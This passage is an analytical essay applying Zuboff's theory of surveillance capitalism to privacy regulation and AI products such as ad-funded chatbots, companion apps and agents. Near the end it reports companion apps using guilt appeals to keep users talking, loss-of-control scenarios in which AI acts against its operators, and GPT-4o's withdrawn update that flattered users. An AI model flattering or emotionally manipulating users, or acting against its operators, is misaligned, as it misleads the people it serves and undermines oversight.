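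The American measures have produced less. In her 2022 article, Zuboff welcomed several bills, including the ban on surveillance advertising and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, and thought the FTC's request for comment might "augur a watershed". None of the bills passed, and the FTC had not proposed a rule on commercial surveillance by the time the administration changed in January 2025.

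By then the House Judiciary Committee, which had received Zuboff's policy paper six years earlier, was also under new leadership. Its Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, called the Digital Services Act "a global censorship law" and accused the EU of "weaponising" the Digital Markets Act against American companies, according to Brussels Signal's *EC will enforce digital laws against US tech companies, says Commissioner Virkkunen* (2025).

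The Commission has used the European laws. In Reuters' *EU says it will enforce digital rules irrespective of CEO and location* (2025), von der Leyen listed cases against TikTok, X, Apple and Meta. Days later, in April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act for making users either pay for Facebook and Instagram or let the company combine their personal data for advertising. The fine bears directly on behavioral surplus, but the law treats the problem as one of consent, so a gatekeeper may combine the data if it properly asks users for consent.

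European critics say enforcement has been timid. EPC's *EU digital sovereignty in the era of Trump*, from a Brussels think tank, describes fifteen years of incremental policy in which the Commission chose "modest measures" and kept tougher ones as a last resort. In AlgorithmWatch's *NGO Letter to von der Leyen on defending digital sovereignty*, campaign groups accuse the EU of delaying urgent cases to placate the US government. Both titles contain "digital sovereignty", so these critics have adopted a different term from Zuboff's. Once the US government began attacking the laws, the argument shifted to who may regulate American companies in Europe, and Zuboff's theory of how those companies make money is less useful there.

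In *Notes from the New Frontier of Power*, written after the 2024 US election, Zuboff uses the term "the fusion scenario" for a new situation in which companies put their information power at the service of the state and the state protects them from law in return. The page introduces papers by fellows of a Harvard program that she co-directs. One of the fellows, Sebastian Smart, groups several Latin American measures together as resistance to surveillance capitalism, including Chile's constitutional protection of "neurorights" and the Brazilian Supreme Court's 40-day ban on X. The court acted because X had failed to comply with legal requirements. Smart's label is a sympathetic scholar's interpretation and is little evidence of why the judges ruled as they did.

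### Abolition or limits

In early 2019 Zuboff listed outlawing surveillance capitalism as the last of several possibilities, after debate, revision, constraint and oversight. By 2022 she had decided that regulation could not work. "There is no bargaining with that which is categorically catastrophic," she wrote, comparing the task to the abolition of slavery and child labor. She took this position four years before the El País essay of July 2026, which repeats both comparisons in the summary under its headline.

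Her case for abolition depends on a sequence. In the 2022 article Zuboff describes four stages of development, each of which makes the next possible:

1. Companies collect data about people secretly and on a massive scale, and turn behavior into a commodity.
2. They concentrate the computing power and expertise needed to draw knowledge from the data.
3. They use that knowledge to steer behavior from a distance.
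4. They gain control of systems that governments themselves depend on. Her example is the pandemic, when Apple and Google used their control of phone software against European governments that wanted to build contact-tracing apps their own way.

If the later harms grow out of the first stage, a law against disinformation or polarization treats a symptom. Zuboff therefore calls content moderation "post-catastrophe" and proposes abolishing the secret mass collection of data instead. She adds that this ban would be content-neutral, so it would not threaten free expression as rules about speech can.

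The invented advertising example shows how a ban on collecting records differs from the campaigners' proposal. A ban on surveillance advertising would lower the predicted click rate from 3% back toward 1%, and the value of 1,000 displays from $60 toward $20. The company would still hold its records of what people searched for and read, and could try to sell predictions made from them to an insurer or a lender. A ban on collecting the records would close those markets too. It would also partly answer Morozov, since the other sources of revenue Zuboff describes need the same data.

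The weak point is the word "secret". Zuboff does not object to a search engine using its own logs to improve results, so she has to distinguish acceptable collection from theft. If the test is secrecy, a company could perhaps pass it by disclosing everything, and her abolition would come close to the consent rules she considers inadequate. If the test is surplus, she again has to define what counts as the service.

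The comparison with child labor is also less favorable to Zuboff than the comparison with slavery. Legislators ended most child labor by regulating it, with minimum ages, maximum hours and exceptions for some kinds of work. In 2021, von der Leyen said she aimed to "limit, by democratic means" the power of the internet giants. The EU's ban on profiling children for advertising resembles the early labor laws because it protects the youngest first and leaves the trade in adults' data legal.

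Zuboff's 2026 essay has a harsher tone than her book. Its headline calls the leaders of the technology companies "totalitarians-for-profit", although in 2019 she had rejected the comparison with totalitarianism. Editors often write headlines, so the phrase may not be hers. In the essay itself, Zuboff describes the Berlin ceremony and writes that von der Leyen "seemed to grasp her historical moment". Zuboff had told her at the ceremony, "we're all counting on you."

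## How the terms are used in debates about AI

Zuboff sees AI as a continuation of the advertising business. In December 2025 El País ran an interview with her under a headline describing AI as "surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand", and she told the paper that it was still based on theft. If she is right, the ban she already wants on secret mass data collection would also deal with much of what is wrong with AI.

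Zuboff's next book may not argue this at length, since the publisher's description doesn't mention AI. The publisher presents surveillance capitalism and democracy as locked in a "death match" and criticizes companies for selling predictions of behavior "in bulk like tons of wheat or barrels of oil". Her 2022 article had the same theme, and Pobedonostsev's *The Anti-Democratic Counterrevolution of Surveillance Capitalism* reviewed a 360-page Russian book that Zuboff published in 2025 under the article's title. In the El País interview, she said she hoped to publish the new book in 2026. Profile Books now lists it for 18 March 2027, and a Swedish bookseller lists it, still untitled, for 6 May 2027.

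Other writers have made at least three claims that resemble Zuboff's: that AI grew out of the data business, that AI can steer people, and that it concentrates knowledge in a few companies. Any of these could be true without the others, and not everyone who makes them got them from her.

### AI as a product of the data business

Meredith Whittaker, president of the nonprofit messaging app Signal, argued in a May 2024 prize speech that AI grew out of advertising based on surveillance, which she called a "toxic model". The NewsBlur page sarcozona reposted the speech. In her account, the Clinton administration wrote the rules for the commercial internet in 1996, put no limits on commercial surveillance and endorsed advertising as the business model. Advertisers want to know their customers, so the platforms collected data and built the computing systems to process it. She said a 2012 paper on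 image recognition then showed that techniques from the late 1980s worked far better with powerful computers and huge amounts of data, and the platforms had more of both than anyone else.

Whittaker's argument in the speech resembles Zuboff's, but she credits the scholar Matthew Crain and never names Zuboff. She uses the term "surveillance business model" instead of "surveillance capitalism", and she starts the story five years earlier, with a government's decision instead of a company's discovery. The speech therefore doesn't show uptake of Zuboff's term, and neither does her 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. There, in *Open Source*, Whittaker (2026) says that freely downloadable models don't change the concentration of data, labor and infrastructure.

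Some of Meredith Whittaker's readers attribute the term "surveillance capitalism" to her when she uses a different one. In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, the blogger Belshaw reports that she keeps bringing the subject back to "surveillance capitalism" in an interview with Slate, but in the passage Belshaw quotes, she again says "surveillance business model".

Whittaker's history is only partly convincing. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks," the 2012 paper, came from the University of Toronto. It describes a system trained on two graphics cards made for video games, using ImageNet, a collection of labeled web photographs assembled by academics. The training data didn't include records of anyone's clicks or searches. Google bought the team's company the following year, and advertising revenue paid for much of the research after that. The evidence that the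 data business financed AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that it supplied the training data. Zuboff's theory, however, is about how a technology's makers earn money from it now, which can't be inferred from who paid for its development.

### Steering people through conversation

"Beware the Intention Economy", by Cambridge researchers Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, describes the closest match to Zuboff's mechanism. They published it on 30 December 2024, according to Conversable Economist's *Will AI bring an intention economy* (2025). The paper uses "intention economy" to mean a market in signals of what people are planning to do. In an example from the University of Cambridge's summary, a chatbot recalls that its user felt overworked and offers to book the movie ticket they had talked about. The offer comes out of a bidding network in which companies compete for people whose plans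 are still forming.

That is almost all of Zuboff's sequence, from collecting data to predicting, selling and steering. But the university's summary doesn't mention her, and it presents the intention economy as the successor to the "attention economy", an older idea about companies competing for people's time. Scholars studying the same industry could easily arrive at the same sequence independently.

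Chaudhary and Penn call the intention economy an "aspiration" of the industry. Their evidence, which consists of things companies have said or released, shows that companies are building the ability to infer intentions, but not that a market in them exists. OpenAI asked in 2023 for data that "expresses human intention", and Apple's App Intents tool lets its assistant Siri predict and suggest what a user may want to do next. But any assistant has to work out what its user wants, and engineers call that "intent" whether or not anyone plans to sell it.

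*Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (2024) goes further, arguing that developers can combine a model's ability to interpret intent with mechanisms that predict and adjust what people do, even intervening in "the fragile ebb and flow of our thoughts". The paper treats this as a continuation of existing "modulatory power". Zuboff would call it instrumentarian power, and a reader who knows only one of the terms could miss that they describe nearly the same thing.

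Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and the resulting decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the law's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

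Those conditions exclude Zuboff's central case. In the invented advertising example, showing the ad to tired people brought ten more clicks per 1,000 displays, and probably none of those who clicked suffered significant harm. The ban would almost certainly not apply, although the company earned a third more by steering people. Zuboff is concerned with small effects across millions of people, while the Act's ban depends on harm to a particular person or group. Her theory and the clause both address manipulation, but that alone doesn't show that the theory shaped the clause.

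### Who decides what people know

*Minds at stake* (2026), a short editorial letter in the journal Cyberspace Studies by Ehsan Shahghasemi of the University of Tehran, cites both Zuboff's book and her 2022 article and calls her theory "indispensable". The letter repeats her three questions about any body of knowledge (who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides) and applies them to chatbots. A search engine points to sources that disagree with one another, whereas a chatbot often gives one answer in their place. The company that trained the model chose the data and wrote the instructions behind that answer, and the user can inspect neither.

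Shahghasemi accepts only half of Zuboff's argument. He adopts her claims about knowledge and power, mentions the prediction of behavior in passing, and doesn't use the terms "behavioral surplus" or "instrumentarian." The omission matters because the problem with chatbots' answers doesn't depend on surveillance. A company that kept no records of its users and made its money from subscriptions could still decide what a billion people read about a war. The letter's remedies therefore differ from Zuboff's. They include audits of models' answers, transparency and public money for noncommercial AI, and none of them would abolish a market.

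Some of the letter's figures are also questionable. It puts ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market at about 80% and Google Gemini's at about 2%, but it also reports 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT and 650 million monthly users for Gemini, so those shares can't be shares of users. The market is concentrated by either measure, though Google is a much bigger part of it than 2% suggests.

### Three products, four steps

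Zuboff claims that AI continues surveillance capitalism. Companies sell AI in very different ways, so this claim is too broad to test on AI as a whole. The table applies her sequence to three products.

| Product | Behavioral surplus | Prediction | Sale | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid coding assistant | Little, if the data only improve the tool | What code will work | Subscription, paid by the user or employer | No built-in motive |
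| Chatbot with advertising | Conversations reused to choose ads | What the user will click or buy | Advertisers pay | Clear motive, which company promises may restrain |
| Companion app | Hard to separate from the service | What keeps the user talking | Usually a subscription | Strong motive, toward staying |

The term "surveillance capitalism" fits the coding assistant worst. Its maker may well keep records of how people use it. Anthropic, for example, said in August 2025 that it would train its models on consumers' chats and coding sessions unless they opted out. But a company that uses such records only to improve the tool is doing what Google did before 2001, which Zuboff accepts. The term would fit better if a database company could pay to have the assistant recommend its product, because the assistant's maker would then profit from predicting and influencing programmers' choices.

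The term "surveillance capitalism" fits chatbots with advertising well, and there are now real examples. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on its platforms. The change excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea, and Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health and politics for ads. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It promised that ads would not influence the chatbot's answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers.

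A promise to keep a chatbot's answers independent of advertisers costs the company revenue, as the invented numbers show. Someone who tells a chatbot that the dishwasher is leaking and guests arrive on Friday has revealed more than a month of searches would. Suppose conversations like this raise the click rate from 3% to 6%, so that 1,000 ad displays are worth $120 instead of $60. If the chatbot also favored the advertiser's dishwasher in its answers, and this raised the rate to 9%, the displays would be worth $180. A company that keeps its answers independent therefore gives up $60 per 1,000 displays, even in years when investors are impatient. Zuboff's theory is most useful here because it identifies the promise that will come under pressure and explains where the pressure comes from.

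Zuboff's definition of surplus is hard to apply even to a chatbot that shows ads. If a user asks about dishwashers, the company can choose a dishwasher ad from that question alone. The chatbot needed the question to answer it, so by her definition there is no surplus. It makes more sense to ask what the company does with the data than how much it holds. Zuboff's own history of Google supports this reading, since Google began by finding a second use for logs it already had.

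AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, make the term harder to apply. An agent that books travel needs access to a calendar, messages and a credit card. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reports Whittaker's argument that agents with this much access amount to surveillance infrastructure. But almost none of this data is surplus by Zuboff's definition, because the service can't run without it. In *Surveillance Capitalism Gets Personal*, Dans (2026) suspects that the race to build personal assistants may be a way to rebuild finely targeted advertising. This is a forecast of how companies will use the access, and they would have less reason to use it for advertising if users paid for the agent.

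*The Hammer Shapes the Mind* (Mishra, 2025) connects the intention economy with companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. It uses the phrase "artificial intimacy" for systems that simulate care to exploit people's social instincts. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. In more than a third, the app answered with a tactic such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In the researchers' experiments, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

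This is better evidence of influence than most of what Zuboff had about advertising in 2019. But the app's maker may not sell predictions at all. It keeps lonely users talking so that they will renew their subscriptions. Gyms and magazines also want renewals, but they have weaker tools for getting them. So the steering Zuboff fears can occur without the market she blames for it. A ban on selling predictions would not stop it, though the EU's ban on harmful manipulation might.

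### Is published text behavioral surplus?

Zuboff's word "theft" seems to fit the training of language models best of all, because developers copied enormous numbers of books, articles and forum posts, mostly without asking. It is less clear whether this is surveillance capitalism or some other wrong.

The argument that training language models on people's writing is surveillance capitalism starts from Zuboff's broadest definition, the taking of human experience as free raw material. People who described an illness on a forum, for example, were talking to other patients. A company took their words for a purpose they could not have foreseen, and now sells the result. A language model is also literally a prediction machine, since it is trained to guess what people wrote next.

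On the other side, an author publishes a novel for strangers to read, and the novel is a work rather than a record of behavior. The developer provided no service to the author through which it could collect extra data. Most importantly, nobody buys a forecast of what the author will do. Predicting the next word of a sentence gives the model's owner no reason to make the novelist behave more predictably, so the step from prediction to steering behavior, on which the theory depends, never happens.

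The second argument is stronger. Training on published text may be unjust, but "surveillance" is a poor description of reading what people chose to publish, and the remedies are different. In June 2025, an American judge treated Anthropic's use of books as a copyright matter, ruling that training on them was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Private conversations with a chatbot are much closer to what Zuboff had in mind, particularly when a company uses them for advertising. The forum posts fall between published books and private conversations.

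### Rent instead of prediction

"Technofeudalism" competes with Zuboff's term for the same readers. Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, popularized it in a 2023 book. He argues that the largest technology companies now act less like market competitors than like feudal lords who charged for the use of land, because they own the digital places where others must do business and charge for access. In *Can we escape AI slavery*, Varoufakis (2026) extends this argument to AI. He writes that a start-up such as China's DeepSeek can wipe out the profits on an AI product overnight, so the big companies prefer "cloud rents" that they can lock in for the long run.

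Zuboff and Varoufakis disagree about what happens to markets. Zuboff thinks surveillance capitalism created a new kind of market, in predictions. Varoufakis describes AI systems that dissolve markets, such as Instacart, which he says lets shops and platforms collude on prices, sometimes without their managers' knowledge. His term fits the paid coding assistant better, because a company that has built its work around one supplier may have to accept whatever price that supplier sets. It fits less well where customers can switch easily. The DeepSeek example weakens his case in this respect, because a supplier cannot charge rent if a rival can quickly match its product. Zuboff's account is still more exact for the chatbot with advertising, where the money comes from a better guess about the user.

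### Owners or systems

People who worry about losing control of AI fear a different danger from the one Zuboff describes. The first International AI Safety Report, which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, describes loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. That scenario doesn't depend on who owns the system or how it makes money. Zuboff is concerned most with those two things, and the danger she describes comes from a system that does exactly what its owner wants.

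The disagreement has practical consequences. Research that makes AI follow its operator's instructions more reliably reduces the risk of losing control, but it also gives an advertising company a more effective tool. Abolishing the secret collection of data would hurt that company but do almost nothing to stop an autonomous agent from ignoring instructions while writing software. In November 2026, the UK prime minister called for humans to stay in control of AI but did not specify which humans, so a platform whose managers fully control a manipulative chatbot would meet the demand.

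The safety report also separates problems that Zuboff treats as parts of one system. It classes the manipulation of public opinion as a malicious use, and market concentration, privacy and copyright as separate risks to society. This is convenient for policymakers, who can assign each problem to a different agency. But such a list doesn't explain why the same few companies keep appearing under several headings, which is the kind of question Zuboff's theory is meant to answer.

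Some critics treat alarm about AI itself as a distraction. Diéguez (2026), in *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles*, writes that the true danger is the elite that controls AI, and that this elite stirs up fear of an apocalypse to avoid regulation. According to Belshaw, Whittaker contrasts the harm that marginalized people already suffer with the harm that powerful people fear for themselves. Larkin (2026), in *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way*, presents Doctorow as milder, wanting people to be angry about monopoly but not "blindly terrified of AI".

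Diéguez may be right about some executives' motives, but those motives are not evidence that their warnings are false. Researchers can test whether an AI system will act against its operators' wishes by studying the system itself. The developer's business model does not settle the question. A nonprofit laboratory with no advertising and no user data could lose control of a capable model, and no one could have foreseen this from the theory of surveillance capitalism.

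The two concerns overlap when commercial pressure shapes a model's behavior in ways nobody chose. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. The company traced the problem partly to a training change that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Zuboff's theory can explain why a company would reward a model for pleasing people, but not why the model went further than the company wanted.
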